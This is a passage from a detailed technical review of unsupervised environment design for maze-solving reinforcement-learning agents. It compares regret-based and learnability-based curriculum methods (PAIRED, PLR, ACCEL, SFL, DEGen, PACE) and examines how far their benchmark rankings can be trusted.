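4. Let the agent attempt those levels again, and report its average solved rate on the new attempts only.

They repeat this for every seed and for a range of values of α. At α = 100, the measure is the ordinary average over all the sampled levels.

Suppose two agents are tested on 100 levels. Agent A always solves 90 of them and never solves the other 10. Agent B solves each level 85% of the time.

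| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean solved rate | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Solved rate on the worst tenth | 0 | 0.85 |

A does better than B on the first three measures and much worse on the last. Which agent is better depends on the use. If the agent can retry after a failure, B will eventually solve any of these levels, whereas A will never solve its ten bad ones.

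Without step 4, the result would be badly wrong. Agent B has no weak levels, but with only ten attempts at each, it will be unlucky on some. The tenth of levels with the lowest scores in the first round would show an average solved rate of about 0.64, only because the researcher picked them for their low scores. On fresh attempts at the same levels, B's average returns to 0.85.

The second round doesn't remove every error. Ten attempts can produce only eleven different scores, so the first round sorts levels roughly. It selects some levels on which the agent was merely unlucky and misses some on which the agent is truly bad. The reported figure will therefore tend to be a little higher than the agent's true average on its worst levels. More attempts in the first round would help, and they take little time on a fast simulator.

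Without the check for a path in step 1, the worst 1% would fill up with impossible levels and every agent would score close to zero. But the check doesn't guarantee that an agent without a map can find the path within the step limit.

CVaR is computed on each agent's own worst levels, so two agents' scores may reflect failures on quite different mazes. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compare methods on the same levels. They plot one method's solved rate against another's for every sampled level, which shows how many levels each method solves more often than the other.

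### Drawn levels or sampled levels?

Rutherford and colleagues object that the levels in hand-designed suites are arbitrary, so performance on them may not represent performance in general. They also object that an average over these levels doesn't test the main promise of much of this research, that agents will cope even with the worst solvable level.

Both objections are fair. In a suite of twelve, each level is worth more than 8 percentage points of the final score, and nobody chose the twelve to be a representative sample. Researchers can also tune their methods on the suite, as Jiang and colleagues did with three of the test mazes in *minimax*. With 10,000 fresh levels, no single level has much effect on the score, and there is no fixed list to tune on.

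But sampled levels also have a serious weakness, because they come from the same kind of generator as the training levels. The worst 100 of 10,000 random layouts are still random, so an agent could score very well on CVaR and still fail in a maze with a deliberate design. CVaR measures how evenly an agent's ability covers its training distribution. The drawn suite gives a rough idea of whether that ability extends beyond it.

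The results also depend on the generator's settings. Rutherford and colleagues normally use up to 60 walls. At that setting, most of the methods they compare score about the same on the drawn levels, but their own method does clearly better on the worst sampled ones. When they cut the maximum to 30, the methods' scores are very similar on the worst levels too. They attribute this to the mazes being easier, since difficulty in MiniGrid depends heavily on the number of obstacles. A CVaR score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the generator and its number of walls.

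For now it is sensible to report both, as Rutherford and colleagues do, along with the solved rate on every drawn level. A better test might combine the two designs, since the CVaR procedure doesn't have to use the training generator. A researcher could sample 10,000 perfect mazes and re-test each agent on the 100 where it did worst. Every level would then lie outside the training distribution, and the test would still measure the agent's weakest results. The step limit would have to be long enough for a complete search, or the worst levels would mostly be those where the goal was far away.

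## How do training methods choose the mazes to practise on?

The alternatives to domain randomisation are meant to spend less training time on impossible and trivial mazes. They change only which mazes the agent trains on, and keep the agent, its network and PPO the same.

### Random mazes and regret

The whole procedure of domain randomisation is to

1. draw a batch of levels from the random generator,
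2. let the agent play them,
3. run a PPO update on the results, discard the levels and start again.

The odds of drawing any given maze stay the same however good the agent becomes. Dennis and colleagues trace this to a rule from Laplace that someone making a decision with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely.

It might seem better to train a generator to push the agent's return as low as possible. But a goal behind solid walls gives the lowest return of all, so a generator trained this way tends to build impossible mazes. Regret removes that incentive. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

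Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ),

where π* is the best policy for that particular level and V is the expected return.

The best possible return on the maze with a 20-step solution is 0.928. Suppose the student reaches the goal in half its attempts, and each success takes 100 steps and earns 0.64. Its mean return is 0.32, so its regret is 0.928 − 0.32 = 0.608 (ignoring the discount factor). Of this, 0.464 comes from the failed attempts and 0.144 from being slow in the successful ones. Regret is zero on an impossible maze, because the best possible return is zero, and on a maze that the student always solves by the shortest route. A generator that maximises regret therefore has to find solvable mazes that the student handles badly.

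### PAIRED: a level designer and two students

The best policy for a new level is usually unknown. PAIRED gets round this by training a second student, the antagonist, and using its return in place of the best one. Each round goes as follows:

1. A neural network, the designer, places the agent, then the goal, then the walls, one object at a time. It sees the whole grid so far, the step number and some random numbers, which help it to vary its levels.
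2. The student and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist get the estimated regret as their reward, and the student gets its negative.

The designer's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the student fails. Suppose the student fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 20 steps and the other in 200. The designer receives a reward of 0.928 for the short maze and only 0.28 for the long one. Once the student learns the short maze, that reward disappears, and the designer has to find a harder maze. Difficulty should therefore rise with the student's ability, without anyone setting a schedule.

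The estimated regret is too low when the antagonist falls short of the best possible score. In the worked example, if the antagonist's best attempt takes 50 steps, it earns 0.82, and the estimate is 0.50 instead of 0.608. If neither student can solve a maze, the estimate is zero even when a solution exists. In a car-racing task, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The designer is also hard to train, because it places dozens of objects before it receives a single reward, which makes it difficult to determine which placements mattered.

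### What the theory guarantees

The appeal of regret rests partly on a theoretical result. A minimax-regret policy is one that makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible:

π ∈ argmin over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ].

Dennis and colleagues prove that the student has such a policy if PAIRED reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The proof also assumes that the designer and the antagonist are making their best joint response to the student. It treats those two as one player whose gain equals the student's loss, so the minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

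Guaranteeing that the student will solve every solvable level requires a further theorem with two more conditions, although later papers often summarise the result as that guarantee. First, some policy must succeed on every level where success is possible. Second, every outcome must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of returns within either group.

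The standard maze reward does not meet the second condition. Successes earn between 0.1 and about 0.996, a spread of nearly 0.9, but the worst success earns only 0.1 more than failure. Suppose one agent always reaches the goal, but only on the last allowed step, even in a maze that can be solved in one step. Its largest regret is about 0.9. Another agent plays perfectly except in one long maze, which it never solves and where the highest possible reward is 0.6. Its largest regret is 0.6, so it ranks higher under the minimax-regret rule even though it fails a solvable maze. A flat reward of 1 for any success, with no discounting, would meet the condition. The theorem may still be a fair guide to what happens in mazes, but it doesn't apply to them with the usual reward.

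Training may also never reach equilibrium. Players that keep adjusting to each other can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that in the original analysis the student chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies. In practice, PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks by gradient steps. The objective is then neither convex for the student nor concave for the designer, so the minimax theorem no longer applies, and no general result guarantees that training will settle. Monette and colleagues think PAIRED is unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues had already acknowledged that learning with several agents may not converge.

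### Storing good mazes instead of designing them

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) does without a trained designer. It draws random levels and keeps the ones that look useful. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, each round works like this:

1. With probability p, pick a level from a store. Otherwise draw a new one from the random generator.
2. Let the agent play the level, and run a PPO update on the result.
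3. Score the level by how far the value function's predictions were from what happened.
4. Keep the level if its score is among the K highest so far.

The choice in step 1 usually depends on rank. The chance of replaying a level is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where β controls how strongly the choice favours the top of the list. Rutherford and colleagues store 8,000 mazes and set β to 1, so the top level gets about 10% of the replays and the tenth about 1%. PLR then adjusts these chances to favour levels it has not replayed lately, because their scores are out of date. This also helps keep the agent from forgetting old skills.

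Robust PLR changes only step 2. When the level is new, the agent plays it and the program scores it, but the agent learns only from replayed levels. With p at 0.5, this discards about half the training data.

Jiang and colleagues treat PLR as a game with two teachers, one that picks levels of high regret and one that picks at random. Learning from the random teacher pulls the student away from a minimax-regret policy and towards one that does well on unstructured levels. They prove that at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best achievable, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns and p is the probability that the high-regret teacher picks the level. In the maze those returns are about 1 and 0, so when p is 0.5 this term is about 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed that anyway. The term vanishes if the student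 learns only from replayed levels. However, the proof assumes that PLR ranks its stored levels by regret, and PLR's original score does not measure regret.

The same paper combines the two approaches in REPAIRED, where PAIRED's designer supplies the new levels and each student has its own store.

Both forms of PLR can only find what the random generator happens to produce, which is almost never a long winding corridor. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL, which builds such levels gradually:

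1. Start with simple levels. In the maze task these are empty rooms.
2. Replay a stored level with a high score, and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few random edits to a copy: add or remove walls, or move the goal.
4. Let the agent attempt the edited copy without learning from it, and score the attempt.
5. Store the copy if its score is high enough.

In between, ACCEL also draws and scores new levels as Robust PLR does. Useful copies go into the store and can be edited again, so walls that make a maze interesting tend to survive, and the mazes become more complex over many generations.

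ACCEL relies on small edits changing regret only a little. This is often reasonable in a maze, but one wall across the only doorway makes a good level impossible. Scoring the edited level before training on it limits the damage. Robust PLR's guarantee also applies to ACCEL, under the same conditions about equilibrium and true regret. Rutherford and colleagues test a version of ACCEL that learns from random, edited and replayed levels, and a "robust" version that learns only from replayed ones.

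### When regret cannot fall

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that training can go wrong even with the exact regret of every level. Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that the agent can't tell apart. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one and at the right end in the other. The agent gets 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, so it can do no better than guess, which averages 0. A policy that always chose the correct end would get 1, so the average regret over the pair stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

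If the agent can also train on ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, its regret on them can't exceed 0.9. A method that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore keep returning to the T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing more to learn there and could still improve on the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Experiments in MiniGrid tested the argument using Robust PLR with exact regret. When T-mazes were available, the agent trained almost exclusively on them and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another experiment, the level could include a blindfold that set all the agent's observations to zero. Robust PLR almost always chose blindfolded levels. Its agents still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than agents trained with the remedy.

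The problem is clearer in a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. Some levels show the agent which lever is correct, while others hide it and make the rewards and penalties ten times larger. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, where a guess is right one time in 64, and its agent then failed on levels that showed it. Its policy still satisfied minimax regret, because that standard depends only on the worst case.

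The remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. It runs Robust PLR for a fixed time, then starts a new store of levels, excluding any that the agent can't tell apart from those in earlier stores. The agent then learns only from situations that the earlier levels could not have produced. In theory, this keeps the original worst-case guarantee and improves the worst case among the remaining levels. The method requires computing which observations each level can produce, which is easy in a small grid but may be impractical elsewhere.

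Some regret is also unavoidable in the standard maze benchmark, but an agent that picks the wrong corridor can turn round and try another, so a wrong guess usually wastes some time without losing the whole reward. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They say that it has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual methods don't measure regret accurately enough to be affected by it.

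### Two stand-ins for regret

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own experience. Both of the usual estimates rely on the value function V.

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how often and how far the agent did better than predicted. It starts from the one-step prediction error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

which is positive when the reward and the next prediction together exceed the current prediction. For an episode of length T, the score is

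PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 ).

The inner sum adds the errors from step t to the end, and λ (commonly 0.95) reduces the weight of later ones. The outer part replaces negative totals with zero and averages the results over the episode.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( Rmax − V(oₜ) ).

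Jiang and colleagues proposed it because PVL depends heavily on the current policy, which may be poor. Rmax does not fall when the policy gets worse. But the agent has to play a level several times before Rmax comes close to the best possible return.

Both estimates can be badly wrong if the value function can't tell levels apart, which is likely when the agent sees 25 squares at a time. Suppose four levels look alike and V predicts 0.5 at every step in all of them. With no discounting and λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

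| Level | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Best return 0.928, never solved | 0.928 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Best return 0.928, solved half the time for 0.64 | 0.608 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Best return 0.928, always solved for 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both stand-ins rank the solvable levels in exactly the reverse of the correct order. They give the highest score to the level the agent has almost mastered, because the agent's return there keeps exceeding the prediction. A real value function's predictions change during the episode, so the error will normally be smaller than in this example.

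### Levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues checked whether this kind of error occurs in practice. They used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers through an 11-by-11-metre map with a laser rangefinder. It resembles the maze task, but the robot moves continuously and is always given the direction of the goal. They ran their best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of these in ten equal bins by the agent's success rate, so that hard and easy levels were equally represented. They then ran the agent on the collected levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

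A useful score should be highest for levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. MaxMC did not correlate with this property, but it correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with this property, but its scores were so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause.

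The study covers one agent in one environment, so it is modest evidence on its own. The levels stored during training strengthen the case. On average, the agent solved the levels in PLR's store about 85% of the time and those in ACCEL's store 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the score used. It solved the median level at least 95% of the time in every case. Much of the replay was therefore practice on levels the agent could already solve.

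Their remedy is Sampling for Learnability (SFL). If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This is zero for a level that the agent never or always solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 0.25, its maximum, at 50%. One justification is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. In the maze task, SFL repeats these steps:

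1. Draw 25,000 random levels and run the agent for 2,000 steps on each, which is at least eight attempts.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for every level and keep the top 1,000.
3. For the next 100 PPO updates, train on batches made up half of these levels and half of new random ones.

Step 1 uses 50 million environment steps, while the agent learns from only about 6.6 million before the next selection. The method is practical only because the simulator is very fast.

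Two further experiments suggest that SFL's advantage comes from its score and not from some other feature. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved PLR and ACCEL, and replacing learnability with PVL made SFL worse. Rutherford and colleagues also tried 1 − p as the score on levels known to be solvable. This score is close to true regret when only success counts, and in JaxNav it did about as well as SFL. Their results are therefore evidence against the usual estimates of regret, but much weaker evidence against regret itself. Without the check for solvability, the same score did badly because impossible levels have the highest 1 − p.

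The exact shape of the formula seems to matter less than avoiding the two extremes of success rate. In JaxNav, a curve that peaked at 60% success did slightly better than one that peaked at 50%, and one that peaked at 99% did poorly. Choosing evenly among all levels with a success rate between 0 and 1 was worse than SFL but still better than the regret-based methods.

PVL and learnability are also more closely related than they look. Suppose the value function knew each level's true average return, pR, where p is the success rate and R is the return from a success. With probability p, the agent would succeed and beat the prediction by R(1 − p). A failure would fall below the prediction and count as zero. The average PVL would therefore be R × p(1 − p), which is learnability multiplied by the return from a success. This fits the suspicion that PVL works poorly because the value function's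 predictions are bad. SFL avoids using the value function by running many more attempts.

SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. It also ignores any level on which the agent has not yet succeeded, even one it could learn with some practice, and it has no worst-case guarantee.

### Newer answers

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to estimate regret more accurately, find a game in which training can converge, or replace regret with a direct measure of learning.

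*A second source of error.* Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep ACCEL's loop and add a term to PVL. They break regret at a single step into three parts: the error in the value estimate, the reward lost by choosing the wrong action, and the difference in what follows. PVL captures mainly the first part. For the last, they train a recurrent network to predict what happens after each action, and use its average prediction error:

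estimated regret = PVL + α × (average prediction error).

TRACED also gives credit to levels that help the agent on other levels. A level's "co-learnability" is the average fall in estimated regret across the levels replayed in the next round. If the estimated regret on three replayed levels goes from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.1. The agent trains on many levels at once, so the score can't isolate the contribution of any one of them. Cho and colleagues say that dividing the credit properly would take too much computation.

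In mazes, the prediction term may give high scores to levels that are unpredictable but not instructive. Movement is deterministic, so the hard part is predicting the squares that come into view. If walls are random, much of the error in those predictions will remain however long training continues.

*A game with a convergence proof.* Monette and colleagues replace PAIRED's designer with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a store. If y is that list and s(π) is the list of the agent's scores on the levels, such as its regret, the two sides play

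min over π, max over y, of y · s(π) + αH(y).

H(y) is the entropy of the list, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. It keeps the probability from concentrating on a single level. For a fixed agent, the best list gives each level a probability proportional to exp(score/α). With scores of 0.6 and 0.3, α = 0.3 makes the first level about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and α = 0.1 makes it about 20 times as likely.

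In each round, the program draws training levels from the distribution y, scores every stored level, and takes a small gradient step for the agent and a much larger one for y. The entropy term makes the problem strongly concave in y, so y always has a single best value. This lets Monette and colleagues prove that training will at some point pass through a policy that small gradient steps cannot improve much.

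This improves on guarantees that hold only if training converges, but it is weaker than a guarantee of minimax regret. The policy it finds may be only locally good, and may not be the last one in the run. The proof also assumes a fixed store of levels, a simpler learning rule than PPO, and a score, such as regret, that falls exactly as the agent's return rises. The practical version uses PPO and keeps replacing low-scoring levels, and some variants score by learnability, so none has the full guarantee.

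*Lost opportunities.* Mead and colleagues argue that PVL looks for the wrong kind of surprise. A hard level should make the agent do worse than expected, and PVL counts those cases as zero. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks for moments when a good outcome seemed within reach and the agent lost it. In a deterministic environment with an accurate value function, the best policy can do at least as well as the most promising point the agent reached. From step t, looking n steps ahead, the estimate is therefore

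Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = (highest predicted return at any point in those n steps) − (predicted return at the end of them),

where each prediction includes the rewards collected on the way. MNA takes a weighted average over different values of n, then averages over the episode.

Suppose the value predictions in a failed attempt are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and the episode ends with no reward. If MNA looks all the way to the end and ignores discounts, its estimates from the three points are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, an average of 0.53. PVL gives the same attempt zero. An over-optimistic value function could indicate lost opportunities in impossible levels, so MNA sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level. This excludes impossible levels, but also possible ones that are still too hard, a limitation SFL shares.

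Mead and colleagues combine MNA with a new kind of designer, DEGen, which builds the maze while the agent explores it:

1. Start with a blank level and a random starting square.
2. Fill in only the squares that the agent can now see.
3. Let the agent take an action, then fill in whatever new squares come into view.
4. At the end, reward each part of the design for the share of the score that followed it.

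PAIRED's designer gets one reward for a complete maze, including squares that neither student ever saw. DEGen gets many smaller rewards, each tied to something the agent did see, so it can more easily learn which choices worked. Since no square is fixed until the agent sees it, DEGen could put off placing the goal for ever, but it would earn no reward for this because unsolved levels score zero. Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

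*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) also returns to a trained designer, but gives it the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels. The designer uses these scores to choose the next level based on what the student can do.

*The size of the update.* PACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, drops both regret and success rate. It scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy:

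1. Let the agent play the level.
2. Make a provisional update from the result, moving the policy's parameters from θ_old to θ_new.
3. Score the level as ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²/α, the squared size of the change divided by the step size.
4. Discard the provisional update, and store the level if it beats the lowest score in the store.

The agent then trains on stored levels, with higher-ranked ones more likely to come up, as in PLR. (θ here stands for the network's parameters and not for a level.)

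The score estimates how much the agent has just improved on a level, without needing extra attempts at it. If J is the agent's expected return on the level, a small change in the parameters improves J by about ∇J · (θ_new − θ_old). A plain gradient step makes θ_new − θ_old equal to α∇J, so the improvement is about ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²/α, which is the score.

Yuan and colleagues present this as motivation, not as an exact account of their training. PPO's clipping and repeated passes over the same data make its updates differ from a plain gradient step. Noise is probably a bigger problem, because a gradient estimated from a few attempts contains random error, and squaring its length adds the variance of that error to the score. Even an impossible maze, where the true gradient is zero, will usually move the parameters a little. The score also measures improvement on the maze being scored, and a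 large change that helps with one maze may do nothing for the others.

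## Which methods do best, and do the rankings hold?

Two methods from 2026, DEGen and PACE, have the best recent scores on the standard mazes, and both beat training on random mazes by a wide margin. The ranking of the older methods is much less certain, because it changes with the software, the number of walls in the training mazes and how researchers match the amount of training.

In early results, each new method beat the one before. In 2020, agents trained with PAIRED solved hand-drawn mazes that agents trained on random levels (domain randomisation) never solved. Robust PLR scored higher than PAIRED in 2021, and ACCEL scored higher still in 2022. Domain randomisation was the weak baseline that every new method was expected to beat.

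### The highest scores

Mead and colleagues tested DEGen on eight hand-drawn levels, with eight seeds per method. Agents trained with DEGen had an average solved rate of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for agents trained on random mazes. The table below groups the levels by type. PVL, MaxMC and MNA are the scores that PLR and ACCEL used to choose levels.

| Training method | Rooms (2 levels) | Spirals (3 levels) | Branching mazes (3 levels) | All 8 levels |
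|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| SFL | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| PLR with MNA | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| DEGen with MNA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

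About 86% of DEGen's lead over training on random mazes comes from the three spirals. Agents trained on random mazes already solve the rooms every time and the branching mazes 92% of the time, so DEGen can improve little on those. One spiral is also a flipped copy of another, which gives the skill of solving spirals extra weight in the average.

The ranking can depend on the mix of test levels. PLR with PVL and training on random mazes have almost the same average, but PLR's agents are better at spirals and worse at branching mazes. Adding a few branching mazes to the suite would put training on random mazes clearly ahead, and adding a few spirals would put PLR ahead.

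DEGen's lead over PLR with MNA is 0.04, about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be luck. Much of the improvement seems to come from MNA, since switching from MaxMC to MNA raised PLR's score from 0.83 to 0.92 without any trained designer. But MNA was not enough by itself, since a designer that used it but had to finish each maze before the agent entered scored only 0.34.

Yuan and colleagues used twelve levels and ten seeds. PACE averaged 0.83, PLR 0.70, Robust PLR and ACCEL 0.65 each, and random mazes 0.60. PACE's lead was spread over more kinds of level than DEGen's. It beat random mazes on all twelve levels, averaging 0.72 against 0.36 in the corridor levels and 0.93 against 0.55 in the branching mazes. But ACCEL beat PACE on SixteenRooms (0.93 to 0.82), and Robust PLR beat it on SixteenRooms2 (0.97 to 0.73).

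The results don't show whether DEGen or PACE is better. On the seven drawings that both suites seem to share, DEGen averages 0.97 and PACE 0.88. But agents trained on random mazes also scored much higher in Mead and colleagues' DEGen experiments than in the PACE experiments (0.81 against 0.62), so something other than the choice of levels must have helped. One likely reason is that the agents in the DEGen experiments trained for 16 times as many environment steps. Jiang and colleagues had already found with minimax that agents solved significantly more test mazes when they trained on 2,048 mazes at once instead of 32.

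### How much is noise?

Ten seeds is a small sample when each agent tends to solve a level either nearly always or hardly ever. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the standard deviation between seeds on a single level is often around 0.4. Even PACE averages 0.73 on SixteenRooms2 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so roughly seven of its ten agents must have solved that maze almost every time and the other three almost never.

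The paper gives PACE's overall average as 0.828 ± 0.198, where 0.198 is the standard deviation of the twelve level averages. It measures how much the levels differ in difficulty, not how much the overall average would change with new seeds.

PACE's best-known figure, 0.964, is an interquartile mean, which leaves out most of its failures on the hardest levels. This measure also increases PACE's lead over random mazes from 0.23 to 0.31. The 95% confidence interval for PACE's interquartile mean is 0.80 to 1.00, overlapping those of PLR (0.61 to 0.95) and random mazes (0.44 to 0.84).

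The overlapping intervals are weaker evidence against PACE than they look, because they seem to reflect differences between levels rather than between seeds. Resampling the twelve level averages for random mazes gives a mean between about 0.48 and 0.72, which matches the interval Yuan and colleagues report for the optimality gap. But every method faced the same twelve levels, so a hard level tends to lower all their scores together.

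The spread between seeds gives a better test. PACE's lead over random mazes is 0.23, with a standard error between about 0.03, if an agent's success rates on different levels are unrelated, and 0.10, if they are perfectly correlated. Even at 0.10, the lead is more than two standard errors. The lead over PLR is 0.13, or between 1.3 and 3.8 standard errors, so it is probably real.

### The dispute over random mazes

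In 2024, Coward and colleagues wrote new versions of five methods for their JaxUED library and gave each about 246 million environment steps, counting any steps from which the agent did not learn. To their surprise, training on random mazes was competitive with the best methods, which challenged the idea that it is a weak baseline.

They also compared their average scores with those from two older libraries, dcd (released with the Robust PLR paper in 2021) and minimax (November 2023). For this comparison they followed earlier practice and gave PAIRED twice as many steps as training on random mazes. ACCEL also got extra steps. In the table, ± is the standard deviation over ten seeds, and S5 is a newer memory network that replaces the LSTM.

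| Library | Random mazes | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcd | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.13 | not reported | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| minimax | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | not reported | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| minimax, with S5 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | not reported | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| JaxUED, up to 60 walls | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
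| JaxUED, up to 25 walls | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | not reported |

In JaxUED with up to 60 walls, random mazes scored 0.69, PLR scored 0.72 with the same number of steps, and ACCEL scored 0.72 with more steps. None of the other four methods differs from random mazes by more than about 1.5 standard errors. In the two older libraries, Robust PLR and ACCEL beat random mazes by about four standard errors or more. The disagreement between the libraries is therefore more likely to come from the code or the settings than from chance.

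PAIRED's rank is especially unstable. It scored below random mazes in dcd and JaxUED, above them in minimax with an LSTM, and level with them in minimax with S5. Mead and colleagues later found that it performed about as well as random mazes.

The rankings differ partly because studies match the amount of training in different ways. The older libraries matched PPO updates, which gave Robust PLR about twice as many steps as training on random mazes, according to the minimax documentation on PyPI, *Efficient baselines for autocurricula in JAX*. Coward and colleagues matched steps, which left Robust PLR with about half the updates. That may be why it fell behind ordinary PLR in JaxUED.

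The matching rule doesn't explain why agents trained on random mazes did so much better in JaxUED than in minimax. These agents learn from every step, and they trained for the same number of steps in both libraries.

A better explanation may be how each library handles unfinished episodes. In each round of training, the agent plays 256 steps in each copy of the maze. Coward and colleagues say that earlier code started every round with new levels, even if the agent was partway through an episode. If an agent needs 100 steps to solve each maze, it finishes two mazes and is 56 steps into a third when the round ends, so 22% of its steps belong to an attempt that never reaches the goal. Long attempts are the most likely to be cut off, and these tend to come from the harder mazes. JaxUED lets the agent finish the episode in the next round. The paper does not report a separate test of this change,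 so it is unclear how much it raised the score.

JaxUED's settings may also have favoured random mazes. Coward and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method, which seems fair. But when Jiang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method in minimax, they arrived at different ones:

| Setting | JaxUED, all methods | minimax, random mazes | minimax, Robust PLR and ACCEL |
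|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

JaxUED uses the settings that worked best for random mazes in minimax for all its methods, so Robust PLR and ACCEL might have done better with settings of their own. Yuan and colleagues used JaxUED's settings for all their methods too, so their baselines might also have done better with different ones.

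Random mazes are a much stronger baseline than the early papers suggested, but a well-tuned version of ACCEL probably beats them. In a later comparison by Yuan and colleagues, which used JaxUED, random mazes came last, but only 0.05 behind Robust PLR and ACCEL. In later experiments by Mead and colleagues, ACCEL beat random mazes by 0.10 to 0.15, depending on the score it used to choose levels. ACCEL has averaged at least slightly more than random mazes in all these comparisons, though sometimes with extra steps.

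### The number of walls

In JaxUED, scores depended heavily on the wall limit for the training mazes. When Coward and colleagues cut the maximum from 60 walls to 25, the score for training on random mazes fell from 0.69 to 0.54 and PLR's fell from 0.72 to 0.47. PAIRED's fell most, from 0.61 to 0.17. For PAIRED, the limit is the number of moves its designer can make while building a maze, so a limit of 25 leaves it little chance to build anything complicated.

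Random mazes had the highest average score at the lower limit. Coward and colleagues call this advantage significant, but the lead over PLR in average score is only about 1.4 standard errors. The lead over PAIRED is far too large to be noise.

A likely reason for the fall in scores is that the test mazes contain many more walls. A perfect maze that fills the 13-by-13 interior has 49 cells and 48 passages between them, which leaves 72 squares of wall. An agent that trains with 25 walls or fewer spends most of its time in open space and rarely has to follow a long corridor or back out of a dead end.

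Other researchers use quite different numbers:

- The generator in Jiang's thesis makes 50 attempts to place a wall, which gives about 43 walls.
- The settings supplied with minimax are for mazes with 60 blocks, according to PyPI.
- Rutherford and colleagues normally allow up to 60 walls, and also tried 30.
- Yuan and colleagues make 100 attempts, which gives about 74 walls.

More walls are not always better, because they can block every route to the goal. On a large square grid, the open squares break up into separate pockets once random walls cover more than about 41% of the area. Yuan and colleagues' mazes are about 44% wall. Their grid is small, so some mazes will still have a path to the goal, but impossible mazes must be far more common than with 43 walls. An agent trained on random mazes has to spend time in the impossible ones too, while PLR can favour more useful levels.

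The scores fit this explanation. Agents trained on random mazes scored 0.69 in JaxUED with up to 60 walls, but only 0.60 when Yuan and colleagues used the same library, PPO settings and number of steps with about 74 walls. PLR's score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test suites may differ and both sets of scores are noisy. Still, the number of walls is one of the few things researchers can adjust to help domain randomisation, so a fair comparison should use a number that suits it.

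### Tuning on the test mazes

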